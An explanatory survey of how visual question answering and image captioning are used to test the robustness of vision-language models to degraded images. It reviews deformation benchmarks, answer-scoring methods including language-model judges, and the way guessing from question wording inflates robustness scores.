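# Visual question answering and image captioning as tests of robustness in multimodal models: what the standard metrics miss

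## Visual question answering, image captioning and the robustness test built on them

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question about an image, either in free text or by choosing from a list of options. Image captioning is the task of describing an image in words, without a question. Vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and produce text, can do both. Researchers commonly use the two tasks to test how well these models handle poor-quality images.

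Robustness here means that the output stays correct when the image is out of focus, badly lit, heavily compressed or tilted. Researchers measure it indirectly by damaging an image, prompting the model for an answer or a caption, and checking how far the score for that text falls. The method requires few resources, but it uses a text score to measure perception, and the score may not reflect what the model perceived. A model may fail to make out much of the picture and still guess the right word, or it may describe the picture correctly in words that the scoring rule does not recognise.

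### The two tasks

In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) defined the free-form visual question-answering task and named helping visually impaired people as one of its uses. They took 204,721 photographs from Microsoft COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects in each, and had online workers write three questions per image. They asked the workers for questions that any person could easily answer by looking at the image but that would stump an imaginary "smart robot". Ten other people then answered each question with a short phrase. In the multiple-choice version, the system picks from 18 candidate answers.

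Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Visual Question Answering*, separate closed questions, which have a fixed set of answers, from open questions about counts, attributes, actions or spatial relations. The mix of questions matters for robustness because the same blur can make distant sheep impossible to count but leave the colour of the grass clear.

For captioning, *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) provides human-written descriptions of images from the same collection. The researchers asked the writers to describe all the important parts of the scene, leave out unimportant details and use at least eight words. Each image has five reference captions, with which a model's caption is compared. A subset of 5,000 test images has 40 each, because many automatic metrics agree better with human judgement when they have more references.

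A question asks about something specific in an image, but a caption writer chooses what to mention. In tests by Agrawal's team, people who saw the image scored 83.30% on the questions, while people who read only a human-written caption scored 57.47%, on a smaller sample. Even a good caption therefore leaves out much of what someone might want to know about the image.

A simple example of both tasks uses a photograph of a gray cat on a wooden table. In visual question answering, the question is "What animal is on the table?" and the reference answer is "cat". In image captioning, the reference caption is "a gray cat sits on a wooden table".

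### From pixels to text

According to the survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025), most contemporary models have three parts: an image encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, or features. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 14 by 14, yields 256 lists. The connector converts these features into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the converted features and the question as one sequence and generates the answer piece by piece.

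Qwen3-VL, an open-weight family that appears in many robustness studies, follows this plan. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), the encoder has 300 or 400 million parameters, depending on the version, and the connector is a small two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of features into one visual token. The largest language model in the family has 235 billion parameters. The design also adds features from three depths of the encoder directly to the first three layers of the language model.

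Not every model has all three parts in this form. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) notes that most models still start from a separately trained encoder, but that Kimi K3 trains its encoder from scratch with the language model and some recent systems have no encoder. In the paper's controlled comparison, an encoder trained from scratch did as well on VQA as a pretrained one for the same total computation. Models without an encoder did worse, most of all at reading text and charts.

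Robustness tests damage the image that the encoder receives but score the text that the language model writes. That model can write a fluent, plausible sentence about a cat on a table whatever the encoder gives it.

### The paired test

Both tasks suit robustness testing because people have already done the expensive work of writing answers and captions for the COCO images, so a researcher need only alter the images. Answers are also easy to score because most are short. In Agrawal and colleagues' dataset, 89.32% of the answers about real photographs are a single word. Captions are harder to score, but they cover the whole scene and need no question.

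The usual design is a paired test. The researcher runs the model on the clean image, deforms the image, and runs the model again with the same question and the same reference. If the model answers "cat" for the clean photograph and "dog" for a blurred copy, its score on that item falls from one to zero. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, write the result for a whole dataset as

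$$\Delta_{A,s} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{A,s}$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the share of correct answers, $A$ is the deformation and $s$ its severity, meaning its strength setting. A model that gets 90% of the questions right on clean images and 82% on blurred ones has a drop of eight percentage points. For the drop to reflect the image alone, everything else must stay put. Saxena and colleagues therefore keep the prompt and the answer format fixed, and they fix the random seeds as well, so that every model receives the same noise on the same photograph.

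A typical example is *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)*, by Ishmam, Tashdeed and colleagues (2024). They took 3,000 images with about 16,000 questions from VQAv2, a later version of the VQA dataset, and applied 14 deformations at five severities, producing 210,000 altered images. LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open model of that period, scored 79.8% on the clean images and averaged 72.5% on the deformed ones. The team also said that the standard VQA accuracy metric was meant for ideal conditions, not for judging robustness.

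Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*, did the same for captioning, among other tasks. In one of their illustrations, the captioning model BLIP described a tabby kitten as a woman or a dog after the image was deformed.

Recent papers still use this design. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for COCO captioning and two VQA datasets at five severities. It measures the drop in score from severity 1 to severity 5, so the figure excludes any harm already present at severity 1. *BRUCE* (2026), a benchmark of scientific questions, tests proprietary models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and uses only multiple-choice questions to keep measurement stable.

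Pairing also makes it possible to examine changes in individual answers, which averages hide and most reports do not examine. *M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) followed 1,500 individual questions through blur, noise, compression, brightness and contrast changes at four strengths, both alone and combined with typing errors in the question. For one photograph, Qwen2.5-VL still gave the correct answer, "Black", under mild blur alone and with a few wrong letters in the question alone, but answered "Brown" when the two were combined.

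All these tests assume that the reference remains correct after the image is altered. This is nearly always true for the cat question, since a dark or tilted cat is still a cat. But mirroring the image changes the answer to "Is the cat to the left of the cup?", and converting it to greyscale removes the evidence for any question about the colour of the table. At the strongest settings a person might fail too, in which case a wrong answer is weak evidence against the model.

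### Deformations and severity levels

The deformations come largely from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* to test image classifiers, programs that only name the main object in a picture. ImageNet-C has 15 types of deformation in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital), each at five severities, for a total of 75 settings. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe these as running from "negligible to pulverizing". They asked researchers not to train on the deformed images, because the test was meant to show how a model copes with damage it has not seen before.

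Later benchmarks for vision-language models kept most of these types and added others, mainly changes of size, shape and orientation. Saxena and colleagues use 49 types. Of these, 42 come in three strengths, and the other seven, such as a horizontal or vertical flip, are either on or off. The table gives one example from each of the main families.

| Family | What it imitates | Example, with the low / mid / high settings of Saxena and colleagues |
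|---|---|---|
| Noise | Low light, errors in transmission | Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.02 / 0.06 / 0.10 |
| Blur | A lens out of focus, a moving camera | Gaussian blur, radius 0.5 / 1.5 / 2.5 pixels |
| Weather | Snow, fog, frost on the lens | Fog, opacity 0.2 / 0.6 / 1.0 |
| Compression | Small image files of low quality | JPEG quality 80 / 50 / 20 |
| Colour and tone | Changes in daylight, edited colours | Brightness at 0.7 / 0.3 / 0.1 of the original |
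| Resampling | Shrinking or enlarging an image in software | Downsampling to 0.75 / 0.35 / 0.15 of the size |
| Geometric | A tilted camera, a change of viewpoint | Rotation by 5 / 15 / 30 degrees |
| Occlusion | Something in front of the scene | Random blocks over 5 / 15 / 25% of the area |

The boundaries between families are partly conventional. Hendrycks and Dietterich class brightness as weather, because daylight varies, and elastic stretching as digital, while Saxena's team class brightness as colour and elastic stretching as geometric. The families also overlap slightly in practice. ImageNet-C images are lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with added noise is also slightly compressed.

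Severity levels rank the settings of one deformation, usually by how damaged the image looks to people, so fog at level 3 is not necessarily equivalent to noise at level 3. Hendrycks and Dietterich's summary figure, the mean corruption error, therefore adjusts for how hard each deformation was for an older reference model. The levels are not comparable between papers either. Ishmam and colleagues use five, with level 0 for the clean image, and Wan and Wang use four. Saxena and colleagues took deformation types from ImageNet-C but set their own strengths. A drop reported "at high severity" is therefore hard to interpret without the actual setting.

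An adversarial image contains a small distortion that an attacker has crafted to make one particular model fail. Tests with common deformations apply the same damage to every model and estimate average performance, whereas adversarial tests are designed to find the worst case.

### What a good robustness metric should do

A score that is to stand for robustness has four jobs, and the cat photograph is enough to illustrate them.

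A caption's score should fall when the model loses visual content. Suppose heavy blur reduces the caption from "a gray cat on a wooden table" to "an animal on a table". The score should reflect the loss of the species, the color and the wood. A VQA question that asks only for the animal cannot measure all of these losses. The model gets full marks if it still answers "cat", whether or not it could still have reported the gray fur.

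Harmless rewording and changes of length should not affect a caption's score. "A grey kitty is sitting on a table made of wood" shares few words with the reference but means the same thing. Chen and colleagues measured the problem by collecting one extra human caption per test image and scoring it as if a machine had written it. On BLEU-4, which counts short word sequences shared with the references and has a maximum of 1, these captions got 0.217 with five references and 0.471 with forty. The human captions scored low because, as the team observed, there are many equivalent ways of saying the same thing. In a paired test, a deformation that changes the caption's style, for example by making it shorter, can therefore change the score even when the content stays the same.

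The metric should also separate invented content from omissions. If a picture shows a cat on a table but no cup, the caption "A gray cat sits on a wooden table next to a cup" contains a hallucinated object, whereas "a cat on a table" is incomplete but true. The invented cup may mislead someone who relies on the caption because they cannot see the picture, while the incomplete caption may be enough for them. A single total score does not distinguish these errors. One-word answers do not separate them either, because answering "dog" instead of "cat" both omits the correct animal and invents a wrong one.

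Finally, a model should get no credit for guesses made without the image. If a question asks what animal is on a table indoors, a model could answer "cat" even when the image is completely black, and it would quite likely be right. Agrawal and colleagues found that people scored 40.81% without seeing the images. The best neural network in that study scored 57.75%, and its question-only version scored 50.39%, so the image added about seven points. Models have improved enormously since 2015, but blurring the image still does not affect the part of a score that comes from guessing, which makes a model look more robust than it is.

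These demands conflict. A metric loose enough to accept "kitty" for "cat" may also accept "dog", which is the error a robustness test is meant to catch. Agrawal and colleagues faced the same problem when choosing how to score answers. They rejected measures of similarity in meaning because these often group together words such as "left" and "right", and settled for exact matching.

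## How answers to visual questions are scored

A robustness figure is the difference between two scores, so it depends on how answers are scored. Researchers score answers by matching them against human answers, by having the model choose from listed options, or by using a second language model to grade them. When a damaged image changes how a model phrases its answer, the effect on the score depends on the method.

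### VQA accuracy

The ten people who answered each question in the 2015 VQA dataset often disagreed, so Agrawal and colleagues based the score on how many of the ten had written the same answer as the model:

$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{\text{matching human answers}}{3},\ 1\right)$$

The official code leaves out one person's answer at a time, applies this formula to the remaining nine, and averages the ten results. This keeps machine scores comparable with human scores, since each person's answer has only nine others to match.

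Suppose three of the ten people wrote "cat" and the model does too. The score is 2/3 when one of those three is left out, because two matches remain, and 1 when one of the other seven is left out, because three remain. The average over all ten cases is (3 × 2/3 + 7 × 1) / 10 = 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.3 for one match, 0.6 for two, and 1 for four or more.

The scoring code normalises the model's answer and the human answers before comparing them. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, it puts everything in lower case, deletes full stops except in decimals, turns number words into digits, drops articles, restores missing apostrophes in contractions, and replaces most other punctuation with spaces. "A cat." then matches "cat", and "Two" matches "2". The list has no step for plurals, spelling variants or synonyms. If six people call the cat "gray", two "grey", one "silver" and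 one "black", the answer "gray" scores 1, "grey" 0.6, "silver" 0.3, and "light gray" 0.

Disagreement between annotators also lowers the highest score a model can reach. If ten people give ten different answers, even the best answer earns only 0.3. Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *The Wisdom of MaSSeS* that a perfect model therefore cannot score 100%. They found that all ten annotators agreed on 35% of the validation questions in the original dataset and 33% in VQAv2. In VizWiz, whose questions come from blind people asking about their own photographs, the figure was 3%.

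Human scores on the original dataset show the same disagreement. People scored 95.77% on yes/no questions but 72.67% on questions whose answer was neither yes/no nor a number. Agrawal's team suspected that exact matching was partly to blame, because it counts "happy" and "joyful" as different answers.

Giving high scores to minority answers can also hide a change in a model's answers. If six people answered "no" and four "yes", both answers get full marks, so a model that switches between them when the image is blurred keeps the same score. *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal, 2023) reports that 38.42% of the yes/no questions examined had both words among their reference answers. With ten annotators, the less popular word on such a question gets at least 0.3. Jolly's team proposed dividing an answer's votes by those of the most popular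 answer, which would give "yes" 4/6, or 0.67, in the six-to-four example and allow a perfect model to reach 100%.

### Wordier and more hesitant answers

Some datasets have only one reference answer per question. The simplest scoring rule for them is exact match, which gives 1 if the model's answer is the same as the reference after normalisation and 0 otherwise.

Exact matching suited the models of 2015. Agrawal's best network picked its answer from a list of the 1,000 most frequent ones, so it could not be wordy. A current vision-language model can write any answer and may reply "a small gray cat". Normalisation removes the article, but "small gray cat" still doesn't match "cat", so the answer scores zero even though it contains more correct detail than the reference. Exact matching also works poorly when the reference answers are long. In *Fully Authentic Visual Question Answering Dataset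 from Online Communities*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that answers averaged 1.2 words in VQAv2 but 173 words in their own collection of forum questions, for which they abandoned VQA accuracy.

Mañas and colleagues measured how often the rule fails by comparing VQA accuracy with human verdicts on about 22,100 answers. In 16.33% of cases, the answer scored below 0.5 although at least four of five people accepted it. In 1.72%, the answer scored high although people rejected it. The team then sorted 400 of the wrongly penalised answers by cause, sometimes assigning more than one. Of these, 34.25% were responses to questions with several legitimate answers, 27.75% gave more or less detail or used more or fewer words than the references, and 21% were synonyms.

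Exact match also rejects correct answers in text-only question answering. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, found that it missed 42% of the correct answers from two recent models and 82% of those from five older systems, including ChatGPT and GPT-4.

A paired test removes only part of this error. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are truly right and $m$ the share of right answers that exact match misses. Leaving aside the few wrong answers that get credit, the measured drop is

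$$a_{\text{clean}}(1-m_{\text{clean}}) - a_{\text{deformed}}(1-m_{\text{deformed}})$$

If $m$ stays the same, the measured drop is too small. With $m$ at 42%, for example, a true loss of ten points appears as 5.8. If $m$ rises, measured accuracy can fall even when true accuracy doesn't. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on both clean and blurred images, but more often adds a remark such as "a cat, although the picture is blurry" when the image is blurred. If $m$ then rises from 10% to 20%, measured accuracy falls from 72% to 64%, and a change in phrasing alone looks like a loss of visual ability.

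A looser scoring rule accepts any answer that contains the reference. On a set of 115 correct and 26 wrong answers, Feng's team found that this rule reduced the number of correct answers marked wrong from 48 to 19, but accepted two wrong answers. *MemLens* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory in vision-language models, notes that the rule also inflates scores when a model's written reasoning happens to mention the reference. This matters for damaged images, where a model may hedge. If the reference is "cat", stricter matching would reject "It could be a cat or a dog", but the looser rule gives it full marks, so the score doesn't show that the model has become less certain about the animal.

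### Multiple choice

Multiple-choice questions avoid most problems of wording because the model only has to name an option, usually by its letter. Software must still find that letter in the reply. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a text-only test of knowledge about early reading, searches for it with six patterns that cover common reply formats. If none of them match, it sends the reply to a language model. It calculates accuracy only from the replies that could be scored and reports the number of unscored replies alongside. *QuAnTS* (2025), a benchmark of questions about time series, counts every unreadable reply as wrong.

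How a scorer treats replies that don't contain a readable answer can reverse a robustness result. Suppose a model gives a readable letter for all 100 multiple-choice questions on clean images and gets 80 right. On blurred images, it gets 72 right and 8 wrong, and for the other 20 it writes that it cannot see enough to choose. Accuracy falls from 80% to 72% if those 20 replies count as wrong, but rises to 90% (72 of 80) if they are excluded.

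Guessing sets a floor under the score. If a model can work out the answer to a share $p$ of the questions and guesses evenly among $n$ options on the rest, its expected accuracy is

$$p + \frac{1-p}{n}$$

With four options, a fall in $p$ from 90% to 70% lowers accuracy from 92.5% to 77.5%, a drop of 15 points instead of 20. With yes/no questions, the drop is 10 points. Real models often guess better than chance by using the wording of the question. To make such guessing harder, Agrawal's team included in their 18 options the ten most popular answers in the dataset and plausible answers from people who had not seen the image.

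The order of the options also matters, because models tend to favour certain positions. If the input is so damaged that a model always picks the first option, its score will equal the share of questions whose correct answer comes first. Circular evaluation counters this by repeating each question with the options rotated. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, confirmed that circular evaluation is effective against position preference, but found that scores still depended heavily on formatting.

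Rosenthal's team tested seven models on five datasets in 48 formats, varying the labels (such as A/B/C/D or 1/2/3/4), the punctuation after them and the separator between answer options. On one dataset, switching from lower-case letters in double brackets to capitals with dots, and changing the separator, moved LLaVA-OV from second-last to first place, a difference of nearly 50 percentage points in accuracy. Part of the cause is how software splits text into units before a language model processes it. For some models, it merges "(A" into one unit, so the plain "A" that the model should output never occurs in the prompt.

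Such extreme swings affected mainly older models, but the format also changed newer models' scores. GPT-5.2-mini, for example, scored between 67.61% and 71.81% on one dataset, depending on the format. A paired test with a fixed format avoids this direct effect, but score drops from two studies that use different formats may still not be comparable.

The team also removed the answer options and had a language model judge the free-form answers. The resulting model rankings agreed only weakly to moderately with the multiple-choice rankings. Agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.67 across three datasets, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The team did not systematically check the judge, so some of the disagreement may come from the judge's errors.

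### A language model as judge

A language model can recognise that "a small gray cat" is a correct answer when the reference is "cat". Mañas and colleagues built LAVE (LLM-Assisted VQA Evaluation) on this idea. Its prompt contains a task description, eight worked examples, the question, the reference answers and the answer to be rated. The language model writes a short justification, then rates the answer 1 (incorrect), 2 (ambiguous or incomplete) or 3 (correct). The formula $s = (r-1)/2$ converts the rating $r$ into a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

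LAVE's judge never receives the image. Adding a human-written caption made little difference overall. In a manual check of 100 answers, the researchers needed to look at the image for only 12, because the reference answers already contained the relevant information. LAVE also discards reference answers that received less than a quarter as many votes as the most popular one.

To test the method, the researchers asked online workers to judge answers that four older VQA systems gave to questions from three datasets. Five workers looked at each image and marked the answer right or wrong. An answer scored 1 if at least four accepted it, 0.5 if two or three did, and 0 otherwise. The workers agreed with each other only moderately, partly because many questions were ambiguous.

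The team then used a rank correlation, where 100 means identical order, to measure how closely each automatic score followed the human one. VQA accuracy reached 60.13. LAVE reached 68.91 with GPT-3.5 as the judge and 64.99 with the open model Flan-T5. BERTScore, which compares texts by numerical representations of their words, reached only 31.47, so similarity alone was a poor measure of correctness.

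LAVE's advantage over VQA accuracy varied. For BLIP-2's answers to a dataset with one reference per question, LAVE with GPT-3.5 scored 60.19 against 41.19 for VQA accuracy. On yes/no questions, however, VQA accuracy scored higher, at 91.37 against 88.40. It also did about as well as LAVE on the answers of an older model, BLIP, on two of the datasets. Mañas and colleagues attribute this to BLIP's higher error rate, since exact matching is good at rejecting wrong answers that a judge sometimes accepts. For example, GPT-3.5 accepted "sink" as an answer to "What is this kind of sink called?" Robustness tests that deform images also make wrong answers more common, so a judge that beats exact matching on clean images may have a smaller advantage on badly deformed ones.

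### How reliable the judges are

Model judges have improved since GPT-3.5. In *MemEye* (2026), a test of visual memory, GPT-5.2 agreed with one person on 69 of 71 open-ended answers. In *MemLens*, Qwen3-VL-235B agreed with the consensus of three people on 93.6% of 484 items. It was too lenient with answers of one to three words, the length of most VQA answers, but *MemLens* corrects for this.

*Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (2026) reports that two people checked all 300 verdicts given by the judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in one test. They agreed with the judge in 95.8% of their individual judgements and with each other in 93.7%. But both could see the judge's verdict while deciding, which may have biased them towards agreeing with it.

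Language-model judges also seem to score answers to questions about images more reliably than word matching does. *CUS-QA* (2025), a dataset of questions about local knowledge, reports that scores based on shared words tracked human verdicts well on text questions but much less well on visual ones. Only the language-model judges avoided a large drop in agreement with human verdicts.

Partly right answers are harder to judge. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small pilot study of text questions, reports that people and model judges easily told answers from non-answers but struggled when an answer was slightly stronger than the evidence allowed. In the final round, the author agreed with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 20 of 30 items and with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 22.

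Automated judges tend to score vague answers lower than people do. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, the judge rejected an answer that people accepted in 10.8% of cases and accepted one that people rejected in 0.9%. Some of the answers it rejected were consistent with the facts but not specific enough. A rubric can also make a judge stricter than people. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) instructed its judge to give partly correct answers zero, but the human checker would sometimes have given partial credit.

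Feng and colleagues ran four language-model graders twice on the same text answers. The verdicts that changed most between runs were "cannot judge" and intermediate categories such as "coarser" or "partial". Blurring an image is likely to produce more answers that receive these verdicts, so grading may become less consistent as image quality falls.

Hedging is the most direct threat to a robustness test scored by an LLM judge, because a model has good reason to sound less certain about a blurred photograph. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports an experiment that added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to existing answers without changing their content. GPT-4o, acting as judge, accepted 92.7% of 844 correct GPT-4 answers in their original form and 73.7% with the hedge. Llama-3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. Human judges' accuracy on a sample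 of 100 items barely changed, from 87.3% to 87.0%.

If 80 of 100 answers are right and all of them become hedged, GPT-4o's rates imply that it would credit about 59 instead of 74. A robustness test would record a 15-point loss even though the content of the answers had not changed. But the effect varied widely between judges. On the same answers, the score from Llama-3-70B fell by only three points, and the score from GPT-4-turbo rose slightly. The experiment used text questions and judges from 2024, so its figures may not hold for current judges or for questions about images.

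Some benchmarks combine judges to reduce such errors. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* takes the majority verdict of three models from different companies. A vote can cancel errors that differ between models, but not a bias against hedged answers if all three models share it. Researchers can guard against that bias by having people check a sample of verdicts on answers about clean images and a separate sample for deformed images, since a check on clean images alone would miss a bias that appears only when answers become more hedged.

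### When "cat" becomes "dog", "animal" or "I can't tell"

Suppose all ten annotators answered "cat" to "What animal is on the table?" and the model gave the same answer for the clean photograph. The table shows how a different answer for a deformed copy would be scored. Its last row uses the categories of *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge whose grading model sorts answers into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not answered.

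| Scoring rule | "dog" | "animal" | "I can't tell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA accuracy or exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer must contain the reference | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiple choice with cat, dog, rabbit and bird | 0 | Not among the options | 0, or left out of the average |
| LAVE | 0 | Probably 0 | Probably 0, but no worked example covers it |
| Four categories | Incorrect | Incorrect or partially correct | Not answered |

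Exact matching gives "dog", "animal" and "I can't tell" the same score, although the first is false, the second is true but uninformative, and the third makes no claim about the animal. In a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that can tell only that the picture shows an animal must still pick one, and if it guesses at random, it will be right a quarter of the time.

The score for "animal" depends on the question as well as the rule. Here the word just repeats the question. In a similar example in LAVE's prompt, "fruit" gets the lowest rating as an answer to "What type of fruit is in the picture?" If the question were "What is on the table?", "animal" would be a coarse but informative answer. LAVE might give it 0.5, the score in its prompt for "a few" when the references are numbers. The grader that Feng's team designed for text questions starts from 0.85 for a coarser answer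 when outside evidence is inconclusive.

*Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment* (2024) ranks answers more systematically, by what they logically imply. If the reference answer is "cat", then "a small gray cat" is correct because it implies "cat". "Animal" does not imply "cat", but it can earn partial credit because "cat" implies "animal". "Dog" cannot earn this credit because "cat" does not imply it.

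Only the four-category scheme records refusals as a separate group, though this doesn't settle whether a model should get any credit for them. If blur spoils 60 correct answers, the scheme can show that 10 became false, 20 became vague and 30 became refusals, while exact match would show only that 60 fewer answers were correct.

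## Questions that can be answered without seeing the image

Under any scoring rule, a model can earn part of its score by guessing answers from the wording of the questions and general knowledge. Researchers call what a model can guess this way its language prior. Damaging the image does not change that part of the score. If a model can answer every question in a test from its language prior, its score stays the same however badly a researcher damages the photographs, so the stable score is not evidence of robust vision.

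Most tests mix questions that need the image with questions that don't. Let $b$ be the share that a model gets right from the wording alone, and $v$ its accuracy on the rest. Then

$$\mathrm{Acc} = b + (1-b)\,v \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta = (1-b)\,(v_{\text{clean}} - v_{\text{deformed}})$$

Suppose a model answers a share $v$ of the questions correctly by using the image, and gets a share $b$ of the rest right without it. If blur cuts $v$ from 90% to 50%, the score drops by 36 points on a test where $b$ is 10%, but by only 12 points on a test where $b$ is 70%, even though $v$ fell by the same amount. Unlike the accuracy of random guessing among listed options, $b$ has no simple formula, and it differs from model to model.

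In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only language model, on 100,000 chest X-ray questions from the ReXVQA benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it outscored every large multimodal model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model had learned patterns in one benchmark's questions, so the result does not mean that models in general can guess this well. But blurring the X-rays, however heavily, could not lower its score, because it has no image input.

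### Balanced pairs, re-split tests and blank images

Goyal and colleagues showed in 2017 that models trained on the first VQA dataset often answered correctly from the question alone (recounted in Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026, *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*). They addressed this with VQAv2, which pairs a question with two similar images that have different answers, such as a cat on a table and a dog on a table. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer twice, so it gets at most one of the two right.

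In 2018, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues redistributed the questions between the training and test sets so that the most common answers differed between the two. If bananas are mostly yellow in training and mostly green in the test, a model that has only learned to say "yellow" gets most of those questions wrong. This method works only if researchers control what the model is trained on, and current models have already learned from web text that bananas are yellow, however the dataset is split.

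*Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2023) included a plain white image among its image corruptions. It compared 11 methods of adapting a pretrained model to a particular task. Full fine-tuning retrains all the model's parameters. The other methods train only a small set: soft prompts add trainable entries to the input, LoRA adds compact updates to existing weights, and adapters insert small extra layers. The main test model was CLIP-BART, which is modest by current standards and takes 224-by-224-pixel images.

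With the white image, the adapted models kept more than half of their clean score on VQAv2 and on two visual reasoning datasets, GQA and NLVR². They kept less than half only on COCO captioning, where there is no question to guess from. The NLVR² result is weaker evidence than the VQAv2 and GQA results because NLVR² asks whether a statement about two photographs is true. Random guessing therefore scores about 50%, which is already 68% of the 73.01% that the fully fine-tuned model scored on clean images.

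The same team found that damaging the question lowered scores more than damaging the image. At the highest severity, one adapter version kept 85.76% of its VQAv2 score when the images were damaged and 77.64% when the questions were. For full fine-tuning on GQA, the figures were 89.20% and 66.92%. The team concluded that language mattered more than vision in these tasks.

That conclusion fits the blank-image result, but the comparison is loose. No common scale measures the severity of both typing errors and blur, and a missing noun can make a question unanswerable even for someone who can see the picture clearly. The effect of text damage also varied widely with its type. For the adapter version on VQAv2, the standard deviation was about 21 points for text damage and 5 for image damage.

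### Visual gain

A researcher can measure guessing directly by running the model without the image. The no-image baseline is a model's score when the researcher withholds the image or replaces it with a blank one. Saxena and colleagues subtract it from the clean score to obtain the visual gain:

$$\mathrm{VG} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\varnothing}$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}_{\varnothing}$ is accuracy without any image. The seven points that the picture added for the best network in the original VQA study were a visual gain in this sense.

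Saxena and colleagues measured it for nine open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. The average was 46.7 points on MMBench, a broad test of perception and reasoning, and 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level exam questions. Individual models ranged from 43.6 to 50.8 on MMBench and from 7.1 to 17.0 on MMMU-Pro.

Visual gain roughly limits how far deforming an image can lower a model's score. If the image adds 12 points, the model can lose only about 12 points. The limit is approximate because a damaged image can mislead a model into scoring lower than it would with no image. A five-point drop equals 42% of the image's average contribution on MMMU-Pro but only 11% on MMBench. The team therefore also reports a relative corruption error, which divides the drop by the visual gain.

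A small gain from adding the image can mean that a question is easy to guess or that it is hard even with the image. Saxena and colleagues read the small gain on MMMU-Pro as a sign that models can fall back on language priors there. Their numbers support this only relative to the models' accuracy with images. Without images, the nine models averaged about 24% on MMMU-Pro and 41% on MMBench, which is easier to guess on because it offers fewer options per question. With images, they reached 36% and 88%. The gain on MMMU-Pro is small largely because the models did badly even with images.

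### When the image is missing and nobody mentions it

The no-image baseline also depends on how the researcher removes the image. A white rectangle used as a replacement is still an image, and a model might answer "white" to a question about the colour of a toilet because the rectangle is white. Leaving the image out avoids this, but then the researcher must decide whether to tell the model that the image is missing.

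Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 without images in two ways. In one condition, they sent the usual prompt, which referred to an image, but attached none. In the other, they added that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess with a reason. On all three benchmarks in the comparison, MicroVQA (microscopy), MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MMMU-Pro, the model was less accurate when asked to guess. Within MMMU-Pro, asking for a guess gave lower accuracy in 23 of the 30 subjects, higher accuracy in five and the same accuracy in two.

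This is odd, since the model has the same question and options in both cases. The team suspects that a model that assumes an image is present draws on hidden patterns in how a benchmark's questions are written, whereas a model told to guess reasons more cautiously from the question itself. This remains a hypothesis, because the experiment covered one model and did not examine how it works internally. Whatever the explanation, silent omission is the better comparison for robustness tests, because in practice nobody tells a model that a photograph is too blurred to be useful. A researcher who tells the model that the image is missing may also underestimate how much it can guess, and so overestimate how much the image contributes.

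The table shows accuracy with images and with silently missing images, calculated from the counts that Asadi and colleagues report and rounded to whole percentages.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Images silently missing | Visual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 62% | 44% | 18 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 45% | 19 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 69% | 32% | 37 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 66% | 44% | 22 |
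| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66% | 49% | 17 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 78% | 38% | 40 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76% | 48% | 28 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 50% | 18 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81% | 45% | 36 |

Over a wider set of four models and six benchmarks, the team found that models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average without images. Chance accounts for part of this. For example, the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD consisted entirely of yes/no questions in this test. The paper also states that, for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. The counts behind the table contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, where the gain was larger.

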